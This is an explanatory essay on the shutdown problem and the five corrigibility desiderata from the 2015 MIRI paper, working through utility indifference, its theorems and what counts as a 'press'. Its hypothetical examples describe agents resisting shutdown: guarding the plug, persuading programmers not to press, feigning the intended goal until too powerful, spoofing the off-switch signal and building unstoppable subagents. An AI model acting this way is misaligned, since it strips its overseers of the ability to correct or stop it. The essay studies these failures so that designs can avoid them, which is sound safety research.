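# The five shutdown requirements in the 2015 corrigibility paper and how each can be read

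## The shutdown problem and the five requirements

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that switches off when people tell it to, leaves that decision to them, and otherwise does its job well. The usual statement of it is from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper by three members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, and one member of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They gave a numbered list of five desiderata for an agent with a shutdown button and knew of no design that met them all. In the abstract, which MIRI had already published in *New paper* (2014), they called the problem simple and "wide-open".

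### Why a maximizer resists being switched off

The agents in the paper maximize expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. Agents that follow this procedure tend to resist shutdown, even though survival is not part of it.

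Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an essay by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, makes the point with a robot whose utility function rewards winning games of chess. An unplugged robot wins no games. Suppose the robot expects to win 100 more games if it keeps running, and assigns a probability of 0.3 to someone unplugging it. If it leaves the plug alone, it expects to win 0.7 × 100 = 70 games. If it instead gives up five games' worth of time to guard the socket so well that nobody can reach it, it expects to win 95. The robot therefore guards the socket, and would do so as long as guarding took less than 30 games' worth of time.

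A program that has no notion of its off switch does not have this problem. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero with an imagined agent called Robot. MuZero does not know that people could turn it off and cannot stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. Robot knows about its off switch and can disable it, so the outcome also depends on Robot's preferences. Soares and colleagues likewise say the problem begins when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents without a button.

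The same calculation gives the agent a reason to protect its goal. Suppose the programmers meant to write a utility function V but wrote U by mistake. An agent that learns of the mistake still uses U to evaluate the proposed correction, and a future spent maximizing V scores poorly under U. Understanding what the programmers intended therefore doesn't lead the agent to accept the correction. It may even make things worse, since the agent now has a reason to pretend to maximize V until it is too powerful to correct.

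Soares and colleagues claim that "almost any utility function" gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the argument needs more premises than its users supply. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and staying on could serve one of them without serving the whole set. Thorstad's main target is the use of the argument to predict existential catastrophe, a much larger claim than is needed to make the shutdown problem interesting. In the chess example, the objection corresponds to changing the value the robot's utility function gives to being off after an unplugging. If that value were more than about 83 games, the robot would do better by leaving the plug alone. Resistance is therefore a property of utility functions written without shutdown in mind, and the design task is to write one that doesn't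 lead to it.

### What "corrigible" meant

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They wanted this behavior to come from the agent's own reasoning, and they rejected two shortcuts that would have left that reasoning unchanged.

One shortcut is to add penalties to the utility function for deceiving the programmers or blocking the shutdown button. The agent still gains if the programmers believe something false, so it searches for ways to cause that belief without meeting the written definition of deception. Even if the search finds nothing, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them. *Corrigibility* compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

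The other shortcut makes the agent uncertain about its utility function, so that it learns from people what to value. *Corrigibility* rejects this using an admittedly oversimplified example, in which an agent must maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans and its programmers plan to steer it by voicing dissatisfaction. The agent has an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. This dismissal is more open to dispute than the one about penalties. Thorstad points to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a family of designs in which the agent treats a shutdown request as evidence that carrying on would be bad, and so may prefer to comply. Whether it does depends on how it interprets the request. This was the concern in *Corrigibility*, because programmers can also make mistakes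 in the rules by which the agent learns.

### The three-step model

To study correction in miniature, the authors gave their agent a button and a very short life.

1. The agent takes a first action, a_1, from a finite set.
2. The programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes a single observation, o, from a finite set O. Some of these observations form a subset called Press. An observation in Press tells the agent that someone has pressed the button.
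3. The agent takes a second action, a_2, from another finite set.

For every first action the agent has a probability p(o ; a_1) of each observation. Its utility function U(a_1, o, a_2) scores the whole course of events. The agent plans backwards. For each combination of first action and observation it finds the second action that makes U largest; call that A_2(a_1, o). It then picks the first action with the highest expected value:

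E[U ; a_1] = Σ p(o ; a_1) · U(a_1, o, A_2(a_1, o)), summed over all observations o in O.

Any tampering with the button has to happen in the first step, because by the third step the agent has already seen whether someone pressed it. Deceiving the programmers, jamming the button and building a helper without an off switch are all possible values of a_1. Whether the agent obeys the button depends on its choice of a_2.

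The model has three utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' "first stab" at stating their goals. It may be flawed, which is why they want a shutdown button. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The agent maximizes the combined utility function, U, and the problem is to build U out of U_N and U_S. The authors' main candidate, utility indifference, adjusts U_S so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. The authors assume a usable U_S, and say in a footnote that this is unrealistic.

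### The five desiderata

A U that solves the shutdown problem must, in the authors' view, meet at least these conditions:

1. U must "incentivize shutdown" if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. U "must not incentivize" the agent to prevent a press.
3. U must not incentivize the agent to press its own button "or to otherwise cause" a press.
4. U must incentivize the agent to construct subagents and successor agents "only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands".
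5. A U-agent should "otherwise" maximize U_N.

A subagent is a separate agent that the original agent builds. A successor is what the original agent becomes, or hands over to, after changing itself. A U-agent is an agent that maximizes U.

"Corrigibility" defines "incentivize" in its first theorem: U incentivizes action a over action b when E[U ; a] > E[U ; b]. The chess robot has an incentive to guard the socket because 95 is more than 70. An incentive depends on the available actions as well as the utility function. If guarding had meant 40 fewer games, it would have been worth only 60, and the same robot with the same utility function would have left the plug alone and looked perfectly compliant to an observer. A trial in which an agent lets people switch it off is therefore weak evidence that it meets Desideratum 2, which makes no exception for cases where resisting would sacrifice little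 utility.

The phrase "must not incentivize" is about the agent's reasons for acting. If a cleaning robot accidentally knocks the button's cable loose, the button stops working, but U did not incentivize the knock if it added nothing to U's expected value. An agent that tries to jam the button because doing so raises the expected value of U breaks Desideratum 2, even if the attempt fails. The requirement only rules out an incentive to interfere with the button, so an agent to which the button makes no difference satisfies it but has no reason to keep the button working.

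In Desideratum 4, "only insofar as" makes the incentive to build an agent depend on that agent's obedience, but doesn't specify how much extra time or effort obedience is worth. For example, an obedient subagent might take a week to build and a disobedient one a day. "Corrigibility" asks how much time and effort an agent should spend to preserve its shutdown behaviour, but leaves the question open.

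"Otherwise", in the fifth item, may be the most ambiguous word in the list. It could mean "in the cases where nobody presses the button" or "so far as Desiderata 1 to 4 leave any choice". The two readings differ in the example of the week and the day. If nobody ever presses the button, the quick subagent is better by U_N, and only the second reading, which puts the other four desiderata first, rules it out. The fifth item is also worded as a demand on what the agent does, while the first four are demands on the function U.

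Without Desideratum 5, the problem would be much easier, because a machine that only waited for the button press and then switched off could satisfy the other four. Thornley's practical reason for also requiring usefulness is that developers may choose to build useful but unsafe agents if safe ones are useless.

### What the list leaves out

Soares and colleagues set out four broader conditions for corrigibility before narrowing the subject to a shutdown button. Only parts of these conditions reappear in the five requirements.

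| Condition for a corrigible agent | Counterpart among the five desiderata |
|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, the programmers' attempts to alter the system or turn it off | Desiderata 1 and 2, for turning off only; no duty to assist |
| Do not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers | Desiderata 2 and 3, where the aim is to cause or prevent a press |
| Tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage | None |
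| Preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems | Desideratum 4, for shutdown only |

The largest loss is probably the general ban on deception. Suppose a purchasing agent's U_N rewards filled orders, and the agent finds that a false report about delivery times would win it a larger budget without affecting whether anyone presses the button. The broad condition forbids this lie, but Desiderata 1 to 4 do not apply to it, and Desideratum 5 favours it.

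The narrower condition leaves out repair. If the wire to the button comes loose and would take an hour to fix, an agent with no incentive to keep the button working will spend that hour on orders instead. People could disagree about whether leaving the wire loose counts as preventing a press, but the broad condition would make that question unnecessary.

Leaving alteration out of the five requirements matters less than it may seem, because once a system and everything it has built are off, its programmers can rewrite it at leisure. *Corrigibility* describes shutdown as "a brute form of correction". Still, an agent could meet all five requirements and resist every attempt to edit it while it runs. Thornley makes the same distinction in a note, saying that corrigibility in the 2015 sense requires shutdownability and also that the agent repair the shutdown button, let people modify it, and keep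 doing both as it builds subagents and changes itself.

Some of the five requirements have no real counterpart among the four broad conditions. The broad conditions don't require the agent to perform its task well. They also don't forbid it to press its own shutdown button, provided it deceives nobody. The authors added that prohibition because an agent that gains from shutdown but cannot reach the button might deliberately do harm to get someone else to press it. Not everyone accepts the prohibition as a requirement, and Thorstad drops it from a later restatement of the problem.

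Both lists include the words "at least". Just before giving the five requirements, Soares and colleagues write that they are "not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails". They say twice that they do not expect to fit real agents with shutdown buttons by these methods. The button is a toy model for studying how to avert bad incentives, and they thought it quite likely that the eventual theory would look nothing like theirs. If they are right about the minimum, a design that fails any of the five has not solved the shutdown problem. But the five are only the tests they could think of in 2015, for one crude kind of correction, and they never claimed that passing them proves a design is corrigible.

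### Conditioning and intervention

To apply Desideratum 5, a designer has to say how the agent should handle the supposition that nobody presses the button. The two standard ways to do this can give different answers.

The usual illustration is a barometer, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A fall in air pressure causes the barometer to drop and, shortly afterwards, a storm to arrive, but the barometer doesn't affect the weather. Suppose the pressure falls on 20 of 100 days, and the barometer reads low on exactly those 20. Storms follow on 16 of the 20, and on 4 of the other 80.

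Conditioning on an event means keeping only the cases in which it happens and working out probabilities within them. The probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). The probability of a storm is 16/20, or 0.8, given a low reading and 4/80, or 0.05, given a high one. These are the right probabilities for someone who checks the barometer before going out, because the reading carries information about the air pressure.

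An intervention sets the reading by hand. Suppose someone holds the needle at "high" on all 100 days. The pressure still falls on 20 of them, so the probability of a storm is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, which gives 20 storms. Holding the needle at "low" gives the same probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this kind of probability as P(storm | do(reading = high)). In a causal diagram, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains, the intervention erases the arrows that lead into the barometer and leaves the rest unchanged. Someone who held the needle at "high" but still used the conditional probability would expect 5 storms instead of 20.

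Moving a barometer's needle by hand counts as an intervention only if the setting is independent of the air pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the pressure and then freely sets the needle to match it. The needle still correlates with storms because its position still depends on the pressure. The experimenter could ensure independence by consulting a randomizing device.

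The shutdown button is like the barometer. Programmers tend to press it when something has gone wrong, so when nobody presses it, things have mostly gone well. An agent that conditions on "no press" plans using only those cases. An agent that supposes an intervention, with the button held unpressed whatever happens, still counts the bad cases at their ordinary frequency. Soares and colleagues use a vertical bar for conditioning and a semicolon for the agent's own action, so E[U_N | O ∉ Press ; a_1] is the value of U_N that the agent expects from taking a_1, averaged over only the cases in which it observes no press.

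## What the 2015 paper proved and what it left in words

Soares and colleagues wrote the five desiderata in English, without formulas to define them. They called the desiderata "intuitive" and then proved theorems about particular utility functions. The theorems are exact, and so is the comparison behind the word "incentivize". But they did not define "prevent", "cause", "obey" or "otherwise", so a designer with a different utility function U cannot calculate from the paper whether it meets the list. They acknowledge this near the end, where they write that a tension between Desiderata 4 and 5 raises the question of how anyone might formalize the list.

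For comparison, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines one property of this kind, an agent's obedience, with a formula: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. H = 0 means that a person asks for shutdown, S = 0 means that the system and any subagents have shut down, and "do" marks an intervention on the request. Anyone with a causal model of the agent and its surroundings can work out whether the equation holds.

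Carey and Everitt nevertheless call the five "formal desiderata", in contrast to the 2015 paper's four broad conditions. The broad conditions say that an agent must not "attempt" to deceive its programmers, and a formula for that would probably need a formal account of intention. The five are closer to mathematics because they concern incentives, which follow from a utility function and some probabilities. But Desideratum 2 still needs a rule for deciding which actions prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, which the 2015 paper doesn't provide.

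### Building the combined function

Most of the exact results are about one function, which Soares and colleagues built by utility indifference. The obvious way to combine U_N and U_S is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, but the agent then has to compare values from the two functions. Adding a constant to U_S doesn't change its preferences, so a shutdown could be worth 2 or 2,000, but the size matters in that comparison. If shutdown is worth too little, the agent has an incentive to prevent the press (Theorem 1), and if it is worth too much, the agent has an incentive to cause it (Theorem 2). A constant chosen in advance can also become wrong when circumstances change. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it more to lose from a shutdown.

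They therefore made the adjustment part of the function. In the three-step model, with first action a_1, observation o and second action a_2, the combined function is:

U(a_1, o, a_2) = U_N(a_1, o, a_2) if o ∉ Press

U(a_1, o, a_2) = U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) if o ∈ Press

The correction term, f, depends only on the first action. Its job is to make the two cases equally attractive, so for every a_1 it has to satisfy:

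E[U_N | O ∉ Press ; a_1] = E[U_S + f(a_1) | O ∈ Press ; a_1]

Once a_1 is settled, f(a_1) is a single number, and the expected value of a fixed number is that number. Moving the U_S part to the other side gives:

f(a_1) = E[U_N | O ∉ Press ; a_1] − E[U_S | O ∈ Press ; a_1]

These are equations 11 to 13 in the paper, which calls the first part of f a bonus and the second a penalty. After a press, the bonus gives the agent what it would have expected from U_N without one, which removes the incentive to prevent the press. The penalty subtracts what the agent expects to get from U_S after a press, which removes the incentive to cause one. Either part can be negative despite its name, as Armstrong (2015) notes of the same two parts in an earlier version, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. If the agent expects −5 from U_N, its "bonus" is −5.

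The idea predates the shutdown button. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI wired to explosives, with a person holding the detonator, and wanted the AI to be indifferent to whether the explosives went off. He picked an event X with two outcomes, ideally a quantum measurement. He then adjusted the utility of the worlds with one outcome by subtracting the expected utility of those worlds and adding the expected utility of the worlds with the other outcome. In his 2015 paper, a signal tells the agent to change its utility function, and a random process lets the signal through almost every time. The correction compares the cases where the signal gets through with those where it is blocked. A short undated note, *Indifference utility functions*, makes a similar comparison among cases in which someone has pressed the button.

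Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, compared a press with no press instead of using a quantum measurement. This is a bigger change than it looks, because the odds of a press depend on what the agent does and a press is usually a sign of trouble, whereas the agent cannot alter the odds of a quantum measurement or learn from the result how its work is going.

### A case with numbers

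Suppose a warehouse robot can start its day by going straight to work or by first spending time persuading the programmers not to press the shutdown button. U_N counts the boxes it packs. After a press, U_S gives 2 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on, so the robot expects a utility of 2.

| | Work | Persuade first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a press | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| U_N if nobody presses | 10 | 9 |
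| U_S after a press | 2 | 2 |
| Expected utility without f | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 |
| Correction term f | 10 − 2 = 8 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Expected utility with f | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (2 + 8) = 10 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (2 + 7) = 9 |

Without the correction term, the robot persuades people not to press the shutdown button, because it would lose most of its utility if they did. The term removes that loss, and persuading people would take time the robot could spend on one more box, so it goes to work instead.

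Both parts of f are necessary. With the bonus alone, a press after "work" would be worth 2 + 10 = 12, more than the 10 from an undisturbed day, so the robot would gain from being switched off. With the penalty alone, a press would be worth 2 − 2 = 0, so the robot would have even more reason to persuade than it had at the start.

In the table, each action has only one possible value of U_N if nobody presses the button. If an action had several, say 12 boxes on a good day and 8 on a bad one, the first part of f would be their average, weighted by how likely each is given that nobody presses.

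### Why the definition is not circular

To calculate f(a_1), the agent needs to know how much U_S it will get after a press. That depends on its second action, which it chooses to maximize U. Because U contains f, the definition of f seems circular.

The way out is that f(a_1) does not depend on a_2. By the time the robot has seen a press, its first action is in the past and f(a_1) is the same number whatever it does next. Adding the same number to every option cannot change which option is best. For every o in Press,

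A_2(a_1, o) = argmax [U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1)] = argmax U_S(a_1, o, a_2),

where "argmax" means the second action that makes the expression largest. This is equation 14. In the example, after "work" and a press, shutting down is worth 2 + 8 = 10 and carrying on is worth 0 + 8 = 8. U_S alone would have given 2 and 0. The gap is 2 either way, and the robot shuts down.

The agent can therefore first choose its second action, using U_S alone if the button is pressed and U_N alone if it is not. Those choices fix the two expectations, which fix f, and the agent can then compare first actions. With more than three steps, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history of actions and observations, as "Corrigibility" mentions in a footnote.

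### Theorem 3

According to Theorem 3, a U-agent that observes a press chooses its second action as a U_S-agent would. The proof is that both agents rank the second actions identically, as the line above shows, so they choose the same one.

Soares and colleagues conclude that U meets Desideratum 1. This is right within the model, but it relies on two conditions that the theorem does not establish. U_S must rank shutdown highest, which the authors assume, and the agent must still be able to shut down. Theorem 3 covers only the second action, after the first has been taken. If the robot's first action was to build a conveyor belt with no off switch, it will then do whatever U_S ranks highest among the remaining options, which may not include stopping the belt.

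### Theorem 4

Let v_N(a_1) = E[U_N | O ∉ Press ; a_1], the expected value of U_N given no press. By Theorem 4, U incentivizes a first action a_1 over another, b_1, if v_N(a_1) > v_N(b_1). The proof establishes the stronger result that the expected value of U for any first action a_1 is exactly v_N(a_1).

1. If nobody presses the button, U is the same as U_N. So E[U | O ∉ Press ; a_1] = v_N(a_1).
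2. If somebody presses it, U is U_S + f(a_1). Its expected value is E[U_S | O ∈ Press ; a_1] + f(a_1). Putting in the definition of f gives E[U_S | O ∈ Press ; a_1] + v_N(a_1) − E[U_S | O ∈ Press ; a_1]. The U_S terms cancel and leave v_N(a_1).
3. Let q be the probability of a press after a_1. Then E[U ; a_1] = (1 − q) · v_N(a_1) + q · v_N(a_1) = v_N(a_1).

The totals of 10 and 9 in the robot's table are the two values of v_N. They don't depend on q, the probability of a press, which is what the construction was meant to achieve. A U-agent will not give up any U_N, measured by v_N, just to make a press more or less likely.

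U_S has also dropped out, which was not intended. Suppose that going straight to work did so much damage that, after a press, every option left to the robot, including shutting down, was worth −200 by U_S. The correction term would rise from 8 to 210, a press would still be worth −200 + 210 = 10, and the robot would go to work as before. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, attributes this to the minus sign in front of U_S, which makes the correction term larger whenever the agent does something that would make things worse after a press. Before the press, the agent therefore behaves as if U_S were not among its goals, and Theorem 6 uses this to show that it will not give up any utility to make its subagents obey a shutdown command.

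### What Theorem 4 does not cover

Theorem 4 does not prove that U meets Desiderata 2 and 3, although Soares and colleagues say that it "may seem to imply" this. The theorem rules out one kind of interference, in which the agent accepts a lower v_N in exchange for a different chance of a press. But v_N is an average over the cases without a press, and the agent can affect which cases those are. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever things turn out badly, the average over the remaining cases rises. In the paper's example, an agent builds an arm to press its own button when a coin lands the wrong way. Because of Theorem 4, the agent gains by managing the news in this way.

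The proof also divides by a probability that can be zero. The term v_N(a_1) is an expectation conditional on the button not being pressed, so it is undefined if a press is certain after a_1. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found this problem when simulating the 2015 correction term in a toy car factory, where the agent could predict the moment of the press with certainty. When Holtman set the undefined values to zero, the agent used its resources to lobby for a later press. No other constant would have made the agent indifferent to the timing of the press. Dropping both conditions from the formula removed the undefined values and improved the agent's behavior, but an agent with enough lobbying power then tried to make the press happen earlier.

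Holtman had to choose how to carry the formula over from the 2015 model, which has three time steps, to the factory, which has many, but the gap exists in the original model too. The plainest way for the agent to violate Desideratum 3 is to press its own button. If that is sure to work, there are no cases without a press to average over, so f(a_1) is undefined and Theorem 4 cannot be used to compare this action with any other. An action that makes a press impossible, such as cutting the wire, is less of a problem. The penalty is undefined, but the agent never needs it, and v_N is simply the expected value of U_N.

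Armstrong had warned in 2010 about dividing zero by zero, and this risk was one of his reasons for preferring a quantum measurement. The 2015 theorems need, but do not state, the condition that every first action must leave some chance that the button will not be pressed.

### The formal status of each requirement

The table lists each desideratum beside the closest result that Soares and colleagues proved. The third column shows how the two are logically related for any function U, and the last gives the authors' judgement of their own U.

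| Desideratum | Nearest formal statement | Necessary or sufficient? | Authors' verdict on U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Theorem 3: after a press, the agent picks the second action that U_S ranks highest | Sufficient if that action is always a shutdown; not necessary | Met |
| 2. No incentive to prevent a press | Theorem 4: the value of a first action is v_N(a_1) | Neither | Seems met, but violated |
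| 3. No incentive to cause a press | Theorem 4 again | Neither | Seems met, but violated |
| 4. Build other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands | Theorem 6: the agent takes the first action with the higher v_N, however badly U_S rates it | Neither; the theorem is a proof of failure | "Fails entirely" |
| 5. Otherwise maximize U_N | Theorem 5: until it sees a press, the agent acts like a U_N-agent that believes none will come | Both on one reading of "otherwise"; neither on others | Met "for an appropriate interpretation", but in an undesirable way |

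Theorem 3 is not necessary for Desideratum 1 because an agent could shut down after a press without otherwise agreeing with U_S. For example, it might prefer a different way of shutting down. Theorem 4 is not sufficient for Desiderata 2 and 3, as the arm shows. It is also not necessary, because a function that gives every outcome the same value creates no incentive to do anything and so meets both requirements, even though its expected value is unrelated to v_N.

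*Corrigibility* is careful in how it words its claim about Desideratum 5. U meets the requirement if "maximize U_N otherwise" means acting, until the button is pressed, as a U_N-agent would if it were sure that the button would not be pressed. That is a possible reading of the phrase, but it leads to the arm, which is presumably why the paper adds that U fulfils even this requirement in an undesirable way. Someone who wanted the agent to pursue U_N while giving every case its ordinary probability, including the bad ones, would have to say that U fails.

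### Failing a requirement and defining it

A paper can prove that a function violates a requirement without ever defining that requirement. If a house has a rule against loud music after ten, a brass band playing at midnight clearly breaks it, even if the rule sets no decibel limit. But certifying that all of next month's parties will keep the rule does take a limit, or something like it, because some of the parties will be borderline.

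The same is true of Desideratum 3. To show that U fails, we need only two available actions, one that clearly causes a press and one that clearly does not, where U gives the first a higher expected value. Building the arm and doing nothing are such a pair. Any acceptable definition of "cause" would count building an arm that presses the button, so the result does not depend on which one is chosen. To show that some U meets Desideratum 3, a designer has to check every pair of available actions, including actions that may or may not count as causing a press. For example, if the programmers switch the robot off when it has nothing to do, it is unclear whether finishing a job early causes a press. Without a definition of "cause", the designer cannot settle such cases and so cannot complete the proof.

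The paper's negative results are more secure than its positive ones. Clear examples are enough to establish the failures on Desiderata 2, 3 and 4, while the successes on 1 and 5 depend on the authors' choice of a U_S that works as intended and one interpretation of "otherwise".

The proof of failure for Desideratum 4 also has limits, because the theorem contains no subagents. It compares two first actions, one better by v_N and the other better by U_S after a press. The paper links this result to subagents by assuming that U_S gives a low rating to any action that removes the agent's ability to shut down fully. This assumption seems fair, since a U_S without that feature would be a poor shutdown function. Holtman objects instead that nothing in the world of the 2015 model can alter the agent's utility function, and attributes part of the negative result to that.

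The failures are also specific to this U. The 2015 paper suggests, but does not prove, that no simple combination of the same form can meet the list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) says the paper "showed the difficulty" of finding a utility function that meets the desiderata. That is fair if it means that serious attempts failed for reasons worth understanding, but it would be wrong to cite the paper as an impossibility theorem.

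Later writers who claim to satisfy the list have had to supply their own formulas. Holtman turns Desiderata 1 and 5 into equations between actions. After a press, the agent must do exactly what an agent with only the shutdown goal would do. Before a press, it must do exactly what an agent with a version of the normal goal would do. These equations can be proved or refuted for a given design, but a proof cannot settle whether they express what Desiderata 1 and 5 mean.

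Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove a similar result for an agent that switches from one reward to another at a set time. The agent acts optimally for the old reward until the switch and for the new one afterwards. Their correction again adds the expected value of the old reward and subtracts that of the new one, but without conditioning on whether a switch happens. They then point out that the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction. The theorem therefore describes the agent's behavior only while the correction is in place, and the agent has no reason to keep it there.

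Others still state the requirements in words. In Thorstad's 2026 restatement, an agent must not "try to prevent" shutdown requests in certain circumstances and must otherwise pursue its goals "competently". "Try" is, if anything, harder to formalize than "incentivize", because two agents can have the same incentives even if only one of them is trying.

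## Deciding what counts as a press and as a shutdown

Desideratum 1, that the agent should shut down if somebody presses the button, looks like the clearest of the five. In the 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues assume which events count as a press and which behavior counts as a shutdown, and they prove in one line that their function meets the requirement. Anyone testing a different design first has to decide what counts as each.

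### Four readings of "pressed"

The three-step model has no separate variable for the button, so nothing can come between the press and the agent's observation of it. In a real machine several things can. Someone might reasonably call any of these four events the press:

- the decision, when the people in charge choose to stop the agent
- the push, when something pushes the button down
- the signal, when a pulse from the button reaches the agent's end of the wire
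- the observation, when the agent makes an observation that belongs to the set Press

Normally all four happen or none does. Each of the following cases breaks the chain at a different link.

| Case | Decision | Push | Signal | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rock falls on the button | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A digger cuts the wire, then a person pushes the button | Yes | Yes | No | No |
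| An intruder spoofs the sensor so that it always reads "not pressed", then a person pushes the button | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether an agent that shuts down exactly when it observes a press meets Desideratum 1 depends on what "pressed" means. If it means the observation, the agent meets the requirement in every case, though with the cut wire and the spoofed sensor this is only because nobody has pressed the button in that sense. If "pressed" means the push, the agent fails in both of those cases. If it means the signal, the agent fails only with the spoofed sensor. If it means the decision, the agent fails with the cut wire and the spoofed sensor, and it also has a problem under Desideratum 5 in the rock case, because it stops work that nobody wanted it to stop.

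The choice also affects the agent's test score. Suppose that in one year people push the button 20 times to stop the agent, but the wire is broken on 2 of those occasions. Falling objects push the button another 3 times while the wire is sound. The agent observes 21 presses and shuts down each time. If a press is an observation by the agent, the score is 21 out of 21. If a press is a physical push of the button, the score is 21 out of 23. If a press is a person's decision to stop the agent, the score is 18 out of 20, and the agent also shuts down 3 times when nobody asked.

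Theorem 3 is a result about what an agent observes, since it concerns an agent that "observes Press". Desideratum 1 mentions the button, which is there to carry out people's decisions. To apply the theorem to those decisions, a designer has to assume that the button, the wire and the sensor all work. Holtman makes this assumption explicit in the 2019 paper, where the agent reads the button through sensor functions that the proofs assume are accurate. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the button with an input terminal. The signal inside the agent matches what people last entered, but only as long as nothing has damaged the terminal.

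### Rocks, cut wires and forged messages

A critic of the 2019 design asked Holtman how an agent whose off-switch channel carries only a 0 or a 1 at each step could tell worlds in which people are pressing the button from worlds in which a rock has fallen on it. Holtman answered that the agent is not designed to tell them apart. Any press is supposed to stop it, whatever the cause. The agent will occasionally stop when nobody wants it to, but Holtman did not trust a machine-learning system to distinguish people from rocks in every future emergency.

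The two also disagreed about whether designers know how to identify such an event in an agent's model of the world. Holtman said that engineers do this routinely for simple binary signals, while the critic thought that even "is the off-switch being pressed?" was hard. They may have had different readings in mind, since finding the signal is easy in many systems, but nobody has a reliable way to point an agent at the decision behind it. Holtman's trade-off seems sensible for a factory, where an hour of lost production usually does less harm than an ignored command. It would be harder to defend for an agent that runs a hospital's ventilators.

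A design can also change what happens when the wire breaks. In a design Holtman describes, a remote operations center keeps sending messages that give the agent permission to carry on with its normal goal. The messages are signed with a private key that the agent does not know. People "press" the button by telling the center to stop sending. The agent treats a lack of new messages as a press, so it stops if the wire is cut, whether deliberately or by accident.

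An agent that obtained the key could still spoof the signal by building a fake center that kept sending permission after the real one stopped. Holtman thinks that cracking the encryption would take very large resources, and that with good security, stealing the key could take large resources too. Those requirements would discourage spoofing, but they don't guarantee that the observation always matches the decision.

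Other writers define the press and the shutdown differently. Carey and Everitt use separate variables for the person's request, the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself. Their obedience formula depends on whether a request leads to a shutdown, so a cut wire counts as a failure even if the agent would have obeyed the signal. Their model can also represent a person overriding the agent's decision by pulling the plug. Thorstad replaces the button with a "shutdown request", which people may make in other ways, such as by shouting.

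At the other extreme, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a single binary variable for both the shutdown instruction and the shutdown. The agent sets the variable to 0 to block its shutdown and to 1 to cause it. This model is convenient for studying incentives, but it cannot represent an agent that receives an instruction and then fails to stop, so a proof in it does not test the hardest part of Desideratum 1.

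### What has to stop

The simplest definition of shutdown in the 2015 paper is a predicate, Sh, which is true of some of the agent's possible second actions and false of the others. The shutdown utility function then needs only two values:

U_S(a_1, Pr, a_2) = c_high if Sh(a_2) is true, and c_low otherwise, with c_high > c_low.

Here Pr is the one observation that signals a press. The warehouse robot's U_S has this form, with 2 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. The programmers list in advance which actions count as shutting down, so within the model there can be no dispute about whether the agent has shut down.

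The first action, a_1, does not affect this score. A robot that builds an unstoppable conveyor belt and later switches off its own motors still gets c_high. When Soares and colleagues consider agents that can build other agents, they therefore make U_S depend on the first action too. U_S is then much harder to write, because it has to evaluate the state of the world the agent leaves behind as well as the agent's final command.

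"Corrigibility" explains in its closing discussion why it calls the assumption of a ready-made U_S unrealistic. An agent that runs on one computer and has barely touched the outside world could save itself to disk and turn off the power. But an agent halfway through constructing a building may endanger people nearby if it lets go of its heavy machinery as soon as the signal arrives. If it has to take down everything it has started, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. The three-step model can't represent that delay, because its agent shuts down in a single action or not at all.

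Shutdown is harder to define when the agent handles dangerous materials. Soares and colleagues suspect that any policy requiring the agent to dispose of them is open to "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an outcome that satisfies a goal as written but defeats its purpose. For example, suppose U_S is maximized only when no solvent remains on the site. The agent could pour the solvent into a river. If the programmers add a rule against pollution, the agent could stay on for years testing the soil for traces. Mistakes in U_S are especially serious because the shutdown button protects the programmers only from mistakes in U_N.

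Carey and Everitt reported in 2023 that the definition of shutdown had received little attention. They add that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that switching off one that has outsourced its work to other agents may achieve nothing. They write that the system should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. These aims conflict during the handover, because handing over an electricity network responsibly greatly influences the world.

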